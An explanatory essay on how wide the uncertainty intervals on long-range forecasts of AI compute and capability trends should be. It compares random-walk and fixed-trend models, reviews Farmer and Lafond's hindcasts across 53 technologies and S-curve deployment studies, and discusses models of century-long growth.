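# How wide the intervals should be on long-range forecasts of AI compute and capabilities

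## What an interval around a long-range forecast has to cover

Long-range forecasts of artificial intelligence usually fit a trend to a quantity that has grown fast and fairly steadily, then extend that trend for years or decades. The most common quantity is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, but others measure what models can do. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) extends the same rate to 2030 and projects models trained with roughly 3,000 times more compute.

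That 3,000 is a point forecast, a single number with no indication of how far off it might be. An interval forecast gives a lower and an upper limit and the probability that the future value will fall between them. The interval around a forecast of AI compute can span a factor of ten or a factor of many thousands, depending largely on assumptions about the process behind the trend. A decade or so of data does little to settle those assumptions.

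### Logarithms, drift and doubling time

A quantity that grows by a constant factor each year appears on an ordinary axis as a curve that keeps getting steeper, with early values too close to zero to tell apart. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal factors, so the same growth appears as a straight line. One unit on a base-10 scale is a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude. The scale also suits errors, because an analyst may know a model's training compute to within a factor of three but hardly ever to within a fixed number of operations.

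The slope of the line is the drift, the average change per year in the logarithm. Fivefold annual growth is a drift of 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. The doubling time is 0.301 (the base-10 logarithm of 2) divided by the drift, which here is 0.43 years, or 5.2 months.

Capability, unlike compute, has no natural unit or true zero. The evaluation organisation METR measures it by time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that an AI succeeds at half the time. This is different from the forecast horizon, which is how far ahead a forecast looks. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that time horizons grow exponentially while Epoch AI's index of benchmark performance rises in a nearly straight line, and argues that the two graphs show essentially the same trend with a transformed axis. If he is right, whether a capability trend is exponential depends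 on the scale chosen to measure it.

In an invented series, compute grows by an average of 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, which is about fourfold, or a doubling every six months. Each year also brings a shock, an unpredicted change with a standard deviation of 0.3 orders of magnitude, so growth is between twofold and eightfold in two years out of three. The forecaster has seen twelve yearly changes.

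### Two models of the same trend

Write *y*ₜ for the logarithm of compute in year *t* and μ for the drift. The first model is a fixed line plus noise, which econometricians call trend-stationary:

*y*ₜ = *y*₀ + μ*t* + *e*ₜ

The second is a random walk with drift:

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + μ + *n*ₜ

Here *e*ₜ and *n*ₜ are the shocks, independent from year to year and zero on average. With no shocks the two models are identical, as Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, note. The difference appears when one substitutes the second equation into itself, year after year, back to the start:

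*y*ₜ = *y*₀ + μ*t* + *n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n*ₜ

The fixed line carries this year's shock only. The random walk carries the sum of every shock so far.

Suppose a chip shortage leaves the invented series 0.3 below expectation in one year, at half the compute it would otherwise have had. Under the fixed line, next year's expected value is back on the line, so expected growth is 0.9 rather than 0.6. Under the random walk, expected growth is still 0.6, but from the lower starting point, and compute stays at half its former path unless later shocks cancel the loss. Both patterns are plausible for AI. A delayed data centre may open a year late with no effect after that, while a lost round of investment may delay everything that depended on it.

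*The Stark Difference Between the Prediction Intervals of Deterministic Trend Models*, a set of teaching notes, derives the interval for each model in the simple case where the forecaster knows the drift exactly. The fixed line's forecast error is one shock, however distant the year, so its 95% interval always extends 1.96 × 0.3, or about 0.6, orders of magnitude either way. The random walk's error is the sum of one shock per year, and its spread grows with the square root of the forecast horizon. In the invented series, its interval extends 0.6 orders of magnitude either way after one year, 1.9 after ten and 2.9 after twenty-five. At twenty-five years, the fixed line's interval allows a factor of 4 in each direction, and the random walk's allows a factor of nearly 900.

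Statistical tests can tell the two models apart, but they need long series. Farmer and Lafond thought most of their series were much too short for these tests to be effective, as many had only 15 or 20 points. They preferred the random walk because it forecast better on average, especially over short horizons.

Choosing the wrong model also distorts the standard error of the estimated growth rate. Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, simulated series of 100 periods with growth of 2.5% a period and shocks of 5%. When they fitted a fixed line to data generated from a random walk, the usual formula gave the growth rate a standard error of 0.04 percentage points, but the estimates scattered by 0.51 points, about twelve times as much. When they fitted a random walk to data generated from a fixed line, the formula overstated the scatter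 tenfold. So an interval around a growth rate may be very tight only because the analyst fitted a fixed line.

Both models assume that some part of the series is stationary, meaning that its statistical properties, such as its average and spread, stay the same over time. For the fixed line, that part is the deviation from the line. The level of a random walk with drift is not stationary, because its average rises every year and its possible values spread further with every shock. Its yearly changes are stationary, because each is the same μ plus a shock from the same distribution, whether the year is 2012 or 2040. Econometricians therefore call the model difference-stationary. A random walk is a more cautious choice than a fixed line, but it still assumes that an average growth rate of 0.6 will hold for the whole forecast.

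### Five sources of error

R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals too narrow* lists four sources of uncertainty in a time-series forecast: random shocks, parameter estimates, the choice of model, and whether the process behind the past data will continue. Forecasters generally count only the shocks. Intervals for AI forecasts also need to cover measurement error, because many of the past values are estimates.

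Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation of its model database, shows how large measurement error can be. The 90% bounds on a training-compute figure are a factor of 3 either way for entries classed as "confident", 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". GPT-4 is classed as speculative because its figure rests on secondhand reports. Capability estimates are also uncertain. METR (2026) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Such errors need not distort the estimated growth rate, because inflating every value by the same factor leaves it unchanged. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human task times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation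 of the analysis. An error in the latest value does affect a random-walk forecast, which starts from that value, but it shifts the forecast by the same amount in year one as in year thirty.

Error in the estimated drift, by contrast, grows in proportion to the number of years ahead. Twelve yearly changes with a standard deviation of 0.3 give their average a standard error of 0.3/√12, or 0.087, so the 95% interval for the drift runs from about 0.43 to 0.77 orders of magnitude a year. Over ten years, this error alone amounts to 1.7 orders of magnitude in each direction. Nau warns in *Notes on the random walk model* that the estimate also depends heavily on how much history is used. Epoch AI estimated that compute for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year over 2010–2024, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. From February 2022 alone, the estimate was almost the same, at 4.4-fold, but the interval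 ran from 1.5 to 11.8. A forecaster who suspects that only recent years are relevant has to accept something like the second interval.

Accumulating shocks would make the forecast uncertain even if the drift were known perfectly. In the invented series, they add more uncertainty than the error in the drift for the first twelve years, and less after that.

Neither calculation allows for changes in the growth rate, which have already happened in AI. Epoch AI found strong evidence that compute growth at the frontier slowed around 2018, to about 4.2-fold a year, though the date and size of the slowdown depended on how two outlying systems were treated. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Capability growth has instead sped up. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found time horizons doubling about every seven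 months, while Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months on a newer and harder set of tasks. That raises the drift from 0.5 to 1.0 orders of magnitude a year. A lasting change like this is called a structural break. Growth rates can also change gradually, and economists who forecast a century ahead use models that allow for this. Recent breaks are hard to confirm. When Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in capabilities, one of its benchmarks had only about a year of data from before the arrival of reasoning models, too little for a test with much statistical power.

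Last, the curve itself may be wrong. Epoch AI fitted the compute data with a simple exponential, an exponential with a kink, an exponential with a jump, and a hyperbola (which accelerates to infinity at a finite date). For notable models, no alternative was robustly better than the simple exponential, but the data could not rule out an acceleration. Curves that fit the past equally well can be many orders of magnitude apart after thirty years. *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) describes ten econometric models of oil prices that used data up to 1980. Their forecasts for 1990 differed widely, and none of their intervals contained the actual price. An audit attributed only about 20% of the total predictive variance to uncertainty within the selected model, which implies that an interval reflecting the total variance would have been more than twice as wide as the model's own.

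### Intervals for a slope and intervals for an outcome

Epoch AI reports that frontier training compute grows 5x a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 4x to 6x. A confidence interval is for a fixed but unknown quantity, here the growth rate. A prediction interval is for a future value, such as the compute of the largest training run in 2031, and has to allow for shocks before then. A credible interval is the Bayesian counterpart and can be used for either. It contains a stated share of a model's probability, given the model's assumptions.

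Compounding Epoch AI's interval over five years gives growth of between about 1,000-fold and 7,800-fold. That looks like a forecast range around the 3,000-fold in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but it covers only uncertainty about the past average rate. The invented series shows how much goes missing. Ten years out its central forecast is growth of 6 orders of magnitude. Uncertainty about the slope alone gives a range of 4.3 to 7.7. With the accumulated shocks included, by a formula that Farmer and Lafond tested on 53 technologies, the range is about 3.5 to 8.5. One year out the gap is proportionally far worse, and the true prediction interval is more than three times as wide as the slope's. More data will not close it: with enough history the slope's interval shrinks towards nothing, while the shocks still to come stay as large as ever. (An analyst who fitted a fixed line to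 the same thirteen yearly levels would report a ten-year prediction interval of only about 0.9 either way.)

Readers can easily confuse the uncertainty of a fitted line with the range of likely outcomes when a chart shades the former and extends the shading into the future. *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, by Zhang, Heck and colleagues, reports three randomised experiments on how people read scientific findings and concludes that even experts mistake the precision of an estimate for the predictability of individual outcomes. In *How visualizing inferential uncertainty can mislead readers about treatment effects* (2020), participants who saw confidence intervals overestimated a treatment's effect, and were willing to pay more for it, compared with participants who saw prediction intervals. Neither study concerned forecasts of trends, but a shaded band on a growth chart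 could mislead readers in the same way.

Prediction intervals are judged by their coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them. Sound 95% intervals should contain about 95 outcomes in 100, but R-bloggers reports coverage of only 71% to 87% for one common family of smoothing models. Chatfield found that intervals across the forecasting literature also tend to be too narrow, and he adds that realistic ones can be embarrassingly wide, of little use except to show how uncertain the future is. Measuring coverage requires many forecasts, and a twenty-year forecast takes twenty years to check. Forecasters therefore usually rely on hindcasts, which are forecasts made using only data up to some past date and then checked against what followed.

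### From levels to dates

Many AI forecasts estimate when compute will reach some threshold, rather than how much there will be in a given year. The time to reach a threshold is the distance to it in orders of magnitude, divided by the average growth rate in orders of magnitude per year. At 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, compute takes 5 years to grow by a factor of 1,000. So two forecasters who share that trend but differ by a factor of 1,000 over the compute a capability requires will differ by 5 years over its date.

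Uncertainty about the growth rate has a less even effect. If a threshold is 12 orders of magnitude away, the series reaches it in 20 years at a growth rate of 0.6 orders of magnitude per year, in 15 years at 0.8, and in 30 years at 0.4. Raising the rate from 0.6 by 0.2 brings the date forward by 5 years, but lowering it by the same amount delays the date by 10. At 0.2 the wait is 60 years, and at zero the series never reaches the threshold. A symmetric interval for the growth rate therefore produces a date interval that extends further on the late side, and the mean date is later than the median.

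Intervals for levels also become asymmetric when converted from the log scale to ordinary units. The ten-year range of 3.5 to 8.5 orders of magnitude is symmetric around its centre of 6, but in ordinary units it runs from about 3,000-fold to 300-million-fold, with a central value of a millionfold. Chatfield shows that an interval converted this way keeps its stated probability, so the asymmetry doesn't indicate a mistake.

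The date on which two trends meet is even more uncertain, because it depends on the difference between two estimated slopes. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates when frontier training runs would have to last longer than a year to stay on trend. Training compute was growing 4.8-fold a year (90% interval 4.1 to 5.6), and the compute that a one-year run could deliver was growing 3.2-fold (2.3 to 4.3). To get an interval for the crossing date, Epoch AI drew repeated random samples from its list of models, refitted both trends to each sample and recorded when they met. At the central growth rates, the gap between the two trends closes by 0.18 orders of magnitude a year. It closes more than twice as fast if the rates are 5.6 and 2.3, and never closes if they are 4.1 and 4.3.

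## Farmer and Lafond's test on 53 technologies

Nobody can yet check a twenty-year forecast of AI compute, but other technologies have records long enough to test forecasts of that length. Farmer and Lafond ran hindcasts of technology costs and compared the errors with those their model predicted.

Farmer and Lafond started from Moore's law, originally Gordon Moore's prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use a generalised form, in which the cost of a technology falls exponentially at a rate specific to that technology. These rates differ widely. After inflation, the cost of a watt of solar capacity fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. The cost of coal has stayed within a factor of about three for 150 years, and nuclear electricity has become two or three times more expensive. A sceptic can fairly ask why any of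 these trends should continue, and Farmer and Lafond wanted to answer with a probability.

### Starting from the last observation

The usual method had been to fit a straight line to the logarithm of cost. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, did this for 62 technologies and used hindcasts to compare several proposed laws of progress. Their solar forecast shows a weakness of the method, which is that it treats every deviation from the line as temporary. Solar costs had risen in the years before 2009, when the data ended, so the fitted line lay well below the last observation and the forecast for the next year was a sharp fall. Industry experts did expect the rise to be short-lived, but a fixed line would have produced the same forecast whatever they thought.

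Nagy and colleagues knew they could shift the line to pass through the last point, which amounts to a random walk. They kept the unshifted line because its errors were more stable and because the literature had always presented these laws that way, but this left a large error even at the shortest horizons. They had no theory of how errors should grow, so they searched for a pattern that fitted and found that the square root of the logarithmic error rose roughly linearly with the forecast horizon.

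Farmer and Lafond switched to the random walk with drift. Their evidence that it forecasts better is a brief comparison with the earlier study's fixed lines on similar data. The larger benefit was that they could derive how the errors grow instead of fitting that growth.

### The forecast error, step by step

Suppose the forecaster has observed *m* yearly changes and wants the value τ years ahead. The true drift is μ, and the yearly shocks have standard deviation *K*. The value that eventually arrives is

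*y*(*t*+τ) = *y*(*t*) + μτ + the sum of the next τ shocks

The forecaster knows neither the future shocks nor μ. The best available guess at the shocks is zero, and the best guess at μ is the average of the *m* past changes, written μ̂. The forecast is therefore

*ŷ*(*t*+τ) = *y*(*t*) + μ̂τ

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + the sum of the next τ shocks

Each past change carries a shock of variance *K*², so the average of *m* of them has variance *K*²/*m*. Multiplying an error by τ multiplies its variance by τ², which makes the first part's variance *K*²τ²/*m*. The second part is τ independent shocks, with a combined variance of *K*²τ. Past shocks tell the forecaster nothing about future ones, so the two variances add:

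variance of the error = *K*²(τ + τ²/*m*)

The τ² term reflects error in the estimated drift. The forecaster estimates the drift from only *m* noisy years of data, and any error in that annual rate repeats in every year of the forecast. The term does not allow for changing growth, because the model assumes the true drift is constant.

The two terms are equal when τ = *m*. At longer horizons, the error in the drift contributes more than the future shocks. With 5 observed changes and a horizon of 20 years, the bracket is 20 + 80, so four-fifths of the expected squared error comes from the drift. With 33 changes, the bracket is 20 + 12.

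The forecaster also has to estimate *K*, and a short quiet spell can make it look too small. Farmer and Lafond therefore divide each error by the estimated *K*. The expected square of this normalised error is

(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (τ + τ²/*m*)

The extra factor is 2 for five changes, 1.22 for twelve and 1.07 for 33. The normalised error divided by the square root of τ + τ²/*m* follows a Student *t* distribution with *m* − 1 degrees of freedom, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal. With twelve changes, a 95% interval must extend 2.20 standard errors either way, compared with 1.96 for a normal distribution.

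This scaling removes everything specific to the technology, so an analyst can pool the errors for transistors and milk, at horizons of one year and twenty years, and test whether they all follow one distribution.

The table below gives the 95% half-widths, in orders of magnitude, for the invented series with *K* = 0.3 and *m* = 12. The fixed-line column comes from an ordinary regression on the same thirteen yearly levels.

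| Forecast horizon | Central growth | Random walk with drift | Fixed line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.6 | ±0.7 | ±0.8 |
| 10 years | 6 | ±2.8 | ±1.0 |
| 25 years | 15 | ±5.8 | ±1.7 |

The ten-year widths are slightly larger than the 2.5 and 0.9 calculated earlier, because that calculation treated the size of the yearly noise as known. At one year, the fixed line has the wider interval, because the forecaster must estimate the line's level as well as its slope. At 25 years, the random walk's interval extends by a factor of more than 600,000 in each direction, and the fixed line's by a factor of about 50.

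Using 0.3 for both kinds of noise is a simplification. Deviations of 0.3 around a true fixed line would give yearly changes a standard deviation of 0.42, because each change is the difference between two deviations, so the series would be more jagged than the one assumed here. The comparison is more accurate if the series is really a random walk. A line fitted to thirteen levels of a random walk with shocks of 0.3 also leaves residuals of about 0.3, so the last column is roughly what an analyst who wrongly assumed a fixed line would report. That analyst's ten-year interval would contain the outcome only about half the time.

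### The hindcasts

The data came mainly from the Performance Curve Database, a collection of published cost series started at the Santa Fe Institute. After removing near-duplicates, Farmer and Lafond had 66 technologies. They dropped the 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant at the 10% level and kept 53, including acrylic fibre, beer, wind turbines, memory chips and DNA sequencing.

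For every year with at least five earlier changes, Farmer and Lafond estimated the drift and volatility from only the latest five, then forecast every later year in the series. This produced 8,212 forecasts, of which 6,391 were for no more than 20 years ahead. They chose a window of five, which they call "admittedly very small", because it allowed so many forecasts, though a practitioner would use more data.

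The 6,391 forecasts amount to far fewer independent trials, because their periods overlap and a single shock affects every forecast whose period includes it. To judge significance, Farmer and Lafond simulated the whole dataset many times, with the same series lengths, drifts and volatilities, and ran the same hindcasts on each simulated dataset. The spread of results showed how much the average error might vary by chance.

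The squared errors grew with the horizon roughly in proportion to τ + τ²/*m*, as the formula predicted, but they were about twice as large as predicted, well outside the simulated range. The plain random walk's intervals were therefore too narrow by a factor of about 1.4. With plenty of data, a nominal 95% interval that is too narrow by that much contains the outcome about 83% of the time.

Farmer and Lafond repaired this by letting shocks spill over into the following year. Each yearly change becomes

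change in year *t* = μ + *v*(*t*) + θ*v*(*t*−1)

where *v* is the new shock and θ is the share of last year's shock that arrives late. With θ above zero, good years tend to follow good years. The yearly changes can look no more volatile than before, yet each shock ends up moving the level by 1 + θ times its initial size, so the errors at long horizons grow. There is a mundane reason to expect some of this. Many of the yearly figures are averages over the year, and averaging a random walk creates positive autocorrelation even where the underlying process has none.

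The right value of θ is less clear. Estimates from the individual series, leaving out eight that looked unreliable, average about 0.25, but matching the actual forecast errors requires 0.63. In a test of the whole distribution of errors, 0.63 passed with *p*-values around 0.2, 0.25 failed with *p*-values between 0.001 and 0.011, and zero failed by more.

The gap between 0.25 and 0.63 suggests that the larger value of θ reflects more than autocorrelation. The data contain structural breaks that the model has no term for, and a higher θ widens the intervals whatever made the errors large. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) had the same problem in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, a follow-up on 51 of the technologies. The autocorrelation that matched the errors varied with the window length and maximum horizon, which they took as a sign that the process was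 changing over time or that the model was wrong. They used the average of the individual estimates, 0.19.

The final intervals fit well partly because Farmer and Lafond tuned θ on the errors it was meant to explain. The fit is still informative, because a single value of θ made the intervals match the errors at twenty horizons at once. Heavier-tailed shocks could not have done the same, because they mostly enlarge errors at short horizons.

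In the invented series, a θ of 0.25 would widen the ten-year interval from ±2.8 orders of magnitude to about ±3.4, and a θ of 0.63 would widen it to about ±3.8. The 25-year interval would widen from ±5.8 to about ±6.9 and ±7.8 respectively, while the one-year interval would hardly change. These figures are approximate because the formula for correlated shocks is less exact with short histories.

The choice of θ also affects tail probabilities. Using 33 yearly changes and a θ of 0.63, Farmer and Lafond estimated about a 5% chance that solar modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. With θ at zero, the same formula gives about 1%.

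The longer windows provide the best evidence that growth rates in this sample were fairly stable. Errors kept falling as the window lengthened from 4 changes to 16, about as fast as one would expect if growth rates were constant. If growth rates had varied a lot, old data would have misled forecasters, who at some point would have done better to discard it. Fewer than a third of the technologies had enough data to test longer windows, and a 20-year test can't rule out that growth rates change over a century.

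### Faster technologies are noisier

Across the 53 technologies, volatility rose with the rate of improvement. In orders of magnitude a year, the fitted line is approximately

*K* = 0.01 + 0.76 × rate of improvement

and it accounts for 87% of the variation in volatility between technologies. US milk improved by about 0.01 a year with a volatility of 0.01. Transistors improved by 0.22 with a volatility of 0.10, and DNA sequencing by 0.36 with a volatility of 0.36. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this in advance. They suggest that investment in technology may involve a trade-off between risk and return, or that rapid improvement may amplify fluctuations.

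If the relation is real, a forecaster shouldn't apply the volatility of a slow technology to a fast one. Uncertainty would also differ much less between technologies when measured in years of progress. Under the plain random walk with twelve past changes, the standard error of a ten-year forecast would equal about 3.5 years of average progress for a technology that halves in cost every two years, and about 4.5 years for one that halves every ten.

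The evidence on fast-improving technologies is thin, though. Five technologies (transistors, memory chips, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing) improved by more than 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, and none of the other 48 exceeded 0.06. Those five strongly affect the slope of a straight-line fit. Farmer and Lafond also fitted a power law, in which volatility was proportional to the rate of improvement raised to the power 0.72. It rose less steeply than the straight line and accounted for 73% of the variation.

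The invented series grows at 0.6 a year, faster than anything in the sample, so both fits have to be extrapolated to reach it. The straight line implies a yearly volatility of 0.46, and the curve implies 0.28. The assumed 0.3 is therefore plausible but near the low end of that range. At 0.46, the random walk's ten-year half-width would be 4.4 orders of magnitude instead of 2.8. Whether real training compute follows the same relation has to be checked against its own record.

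### Who is in the sample

The 13 excluded series include crude oil, petrol, maize, cane sugar and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of improving technologies, but Farmer and Lafond used the full series to decide which to exclude. A forecaster partway through the record would not have known which technologies would show significant improvement over the whole of it. A technology that improved quickly and then stalled or reversed is more likely to be excluded, and its forecast errors would have been among the largest. The hindcasts therefore probably understate the risk of extrapolating a trend that looks strong today.

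Only a few technologies supply the long-range forecasts among the 6,391. A series needs at least 26 years of data to yield one twenty-year forecast from a five-change window, and by the lengths in the paper only nine of the 53 have that. US milk, with 79 years, supplies about a fifth of all the forecasts and 54 of the 121 that look exactly twenty years ahead. Farmer and Lafond found that the overall pattern held when they weighted each technology equally or dropped half of them at random, but neither check adds more long series. They also found signs of bias beyond 11 years, with technologies improving slightly more slowly than forecast.

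The mix of technologies is also unusual, with 39 of the 53 classed as chemicals, which here include metals such as aluminium, and only four as computer or electronic hardware. The data are also not corrected for changes in quality, although a television set from one decade is not the same product as one from the next. Farmer and Lafond argue that cleaner data would improve the forecasts. That is probably right for random measurement errors, but cleaner data would not correct for the selection of successful technologies.

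### Whether production data narrow the interval

Knowing what drives a trend might allow a forecaster to use a narrower interval than simply extending the trend would. One possible driver is cumulative production. Under Wright's law, also called the experience curve and named after a 1936 study of aircraft manufacture, cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever produced doubles. Lafond and colleagues repeated the hindcasts with this law in place of a time trend. They used the true future production figures, which gave the law a large advantage because no real forecaster would have them.

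It barely helped. The two methods' errors usually had the same sign and a similar size, and Wright's law came out only slightly ahead. The mathematics explains why. In this version the expected squared error is the shock variance multiplied by

τ + (total future growth in experience)² / (sum of squared past yearly growth in experience)

where experience is the logarithm of cumulative production. If experience grows by the same amount *r* every year, the fraction is τ²*r*²/*mr*², which is τ²/*m* again. Cumulative production is a running total, so it smooths out the ups and downs of annual output and tends to grow at a nearly constant rate. For most of these products, it carried little information that the calendar did not.

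Under the formula, the two would differ if production growth changed. If production grows twice as fast as it did in the past, the second term quadruples, because the forecaster is extrapolating further along the curve than the number of years suggests. For solar modules, the intervals were almost identical, assuming that past production growth continued. The estimated yearly volatility, in natural logarithms, was 0.145 under Wright's law and 0.153 under the time trend.

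### Later tests on energy costs and deployment

Experts do worse than these simple models, at least on energy. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Verdolini and three co-authors, 2021) compared forecasts made in various past years with the 2019 costs of six energy technologies. The models predicted costs from either time or deployment. Their 5th-to-95th percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, according to one of the co-authors in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an article from CMCC, an Italian climate research centre. The experts' ranges for 2030 were again generally narrower than the models'.

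None of these forecasts looked more than ten years ahead. In five of the six technologies, the central forecasts were too high because progress beat the trend. This is the opposite of the long-horizon bias in the 53-technology test. Verdolini and co-authors attribute the faster progress to structural change across the energy sector, driven by widespread policies and by social and market forces. The same policies and markets affected several technologies at once, so the five misses are not independent evidence. A model that estimates each technology's shocks separately does not account for these shared influences.

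Both studies concern unit costs. Training compute is a quantity, so a closer comparison would be with how much of a technology people produce or use. Farmer and Lafond were less confident about forecasting production, which they thought more likely than cost to depart systematically from exponential growth. They offered one extrapolation, for solar energy, without an error range. Solar had grown 42.5% a year for three decades and supplied about 0.22% of the world's primary energy. If its growth and that of total energy use both continued, solar would reach 20% in 2027.

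Solar will fall well short of 20%. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford doctoral thesis supervised in part by Farmer and Lafond, puts solar output in 2024 at 1.9 petawatt-hours and the useful energy the world consumes at roughly 80, a share of about 2%. Primary and useful energy are different measures, so the two shares are not strictly comparable, but getting from 2% to 20% in three years would take more than eightfold growth. At the current rate of about 30% a year, solar will little more than double in that time. The slowdown from 42.5% to 30% a year makes a modest difference in any one year, but it compounds into a large one over a decade.

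Wagenvoort replaces the exponential with an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, accelerates and then levels off at a ceiling. For one chapter, written with Lafond, Farmer and Joel Dyer, he collected 1,362 series on technology deployment and kept 120 that had reached at least 80% of their estimated ceiling. Hindcasts made when a technology was at 5% of its eventual level were typically within a factor of two of the outcome, in some cases up to a century ahead.

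The stated ranges did less well, as they were somewhat overconfident in the upper tail and technologies overshot them too often. Wagenvoort and his co-authors widened the ranges by an amount fitted to the hindcasts. When they applied the same procedure to simulated data that obeyed their model exactly, the ranges needed almost no widening, which suggests that the excess errors in the real data come from something the S-curve leaves out. The sample is again biased towards successful technologies, because those that failed early never matured enough to be included.

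Their forecasts for 2050 show how much the width of an interval depends on the stage of growth. Wind power's growth has begun to slow, and its 90% interval is 4 to 17 petawatt-hours a year. Solar is still so close to exponential growth that today's output could be anywhere from 0.3% to 14% of its ceiling. The thesis gives solar a 90% interval of 13 to 470 petawatt-hours a year. The working-paper version, *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026), gives about 18 to 290. The medians are nearly the same, at about 80 and 85, but the upper limit is 36 times the lower in the thesis and 16 times the lower in the working paper.

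## Century-long forecasts of economic growth

Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts gave some support to assuming a constant growth rate over twenty years, but the assumption is harder to defend over a century. Income per head in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, grew 1.2% a year from 1901 to 1930, 2.9% from 1961 to 1990 and 1.4% from 1991 to 2017. Economists who forecast that far ahead therefore often let the growth rate vary, and the width of their intervals depends heavily on how they model that variation.

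Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, forecast income per head in 113 countries over the next hundred years, mainly to help estimate the economic damage from carbon emissions. In their model, growth drifts from a long-run average but eventually returns to it, and their central forecast is that the trend common to all countries rises sixfold over the century. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, made growth depend on the size of the world economy. His median forecast is that output becomes infinite in 2047. He wrote the paper at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which funds AI safety work, and he names AI as the most plausible cause of a great acceleration.

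### Three assumptions about the growth rate

Write *g*ₜ for the growth rate in year *t*. The level of the series follows

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *g*ₜ₋₁ + *n*ₜ

where *n*ₜ is the usual yearly shock, with standard deviation *K*. The growth rate can then behave in three ways:

- Constant: *g*ₜ = μ
- Mean-reverting: *g*ₜ = μ + φ(*g*ₜ₋₁ − μ) + *s*ₜ
- Random walk: *g*ₜ = *g*ₜ₋₁ + *s*ₜ

Here *s*ₜ is a slope shock, a change in the growth rate itself, with standard deviation σ. The persistence φ is the share of any departure from average growth that remains the next year. When φ is 0.8, half of a departure is gone in about three years.

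Suppose the forecaster knows every parameter and today's growth rate, so that only future shocks cause errors. With constant growth, τ yearly shocks add up and the variance is *K*²τ, as before.

With a random-walk growth rate, a slope shock never fades. If *k* years of the forecast remain when it arrives, it moves the final level by *k* times its own size. The first year's slope shock has τ − 1 years left to act, the next has τ − 2, and so on, which gives

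variance = *K*²τ + σ²[1² + 2² + … + (τ − 1)²] = *K*²τ + σ²(τ − 1)τ(2τ − 1)/6

For large τ the second term is close to σ²τ³/3. Doubling the horizon then multiplies the variance by eight.

If growth reverts to its mean, the same slope shock adds 1 + φ + φ² + … for as many years as remain. That sum can never exceed 1/(1 − φ), which is 5 when φ is 0.8. Each slope shock therefore ends up as a permanent change in the level of about five times its size, and at long horizons each extra year adds

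*K*² + σ²/(1 − φ)²

to the variance. The variance ends up growing in proportion to τ again, as it does for an ordinary random walk with larger shocks.

The invented compute series has a *K* of 0.3. Adding slope shocks of 0.1 a year and a persistence of 0.8 gives these standard deviations, in orders of magnitude:

| Forecast horizon | Constant growth | Mean-reverting growth | Random-walk growth |
|---|---|---|---|
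| 1 year | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 5 years | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 10 years | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 25 years | 1.5 | 2.6 | 7.2 |
| 50 years | 2.1 | 3.9 | 20.2 |

The choice of growth assumption hardly matters at five years. At 25 years, the central forecast is growth of 15 orders of magnitude under all three assumptions, but the 95% interval is ± 2.9 orders of magnitude with constant growth, ± 5.1 with mean reversion and ± 14 with a random walk. The random-walk interval runs from roughly a tenfold increase to an increase of 29 orders of magnitude. The random walk also implies about one chance in nine that compute will be shrinking by then.

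Error in the estimated parameters widens the intervals further. Even with constant growth, Farmer and Lafond's formula raises the 25-year figure from 1.5 to 2.6 when growth is estimated from twelve observed changes. A mean-reverting slope raises it by the same amount when all the parameters are known.

### The same models in forecasting software

Structural time-series software treats a series as a sum of hidden parts, such as a level and a slope, each with its own shocks. In a local linear trend model, the slope follows a random walk. TensorFlow's documentation recommends this model for trends that are consistent over short periods but may evolve, and warns that it can produce very uncertain forecasts because uncertainty over the slope "compounds quickly".

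Developers therefore offer a second version, the semi-local linear trend, in which the slope reverts to a long-run mean. R Documentation's *Semilocal Linear Trend*, a manual page for the forecasting package bsts, describes it as more useful for long-term forecasting because a mean-reverting slope varies less than a random walk far into the future. According to the TensorFlow page on this version, the slope's variance stays bounded, so long forecasts often have "more reasonable uncertainties". Unofficial Google Data Science's *Fitting Bayesian structural time series with the bsts R package* (2017) treats the local linear trend as inappropriate in a worked example of long-term forecasting and uses the semi-local one instead.

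These are sensible reasons to prefer the narrower interval, but they are not evidence that growth reverts to a mean. A forecaster who tries the local linear trend, finds its interval absurdly wide and switches to the other version has relied on a prior belief about how wide the interval should be.

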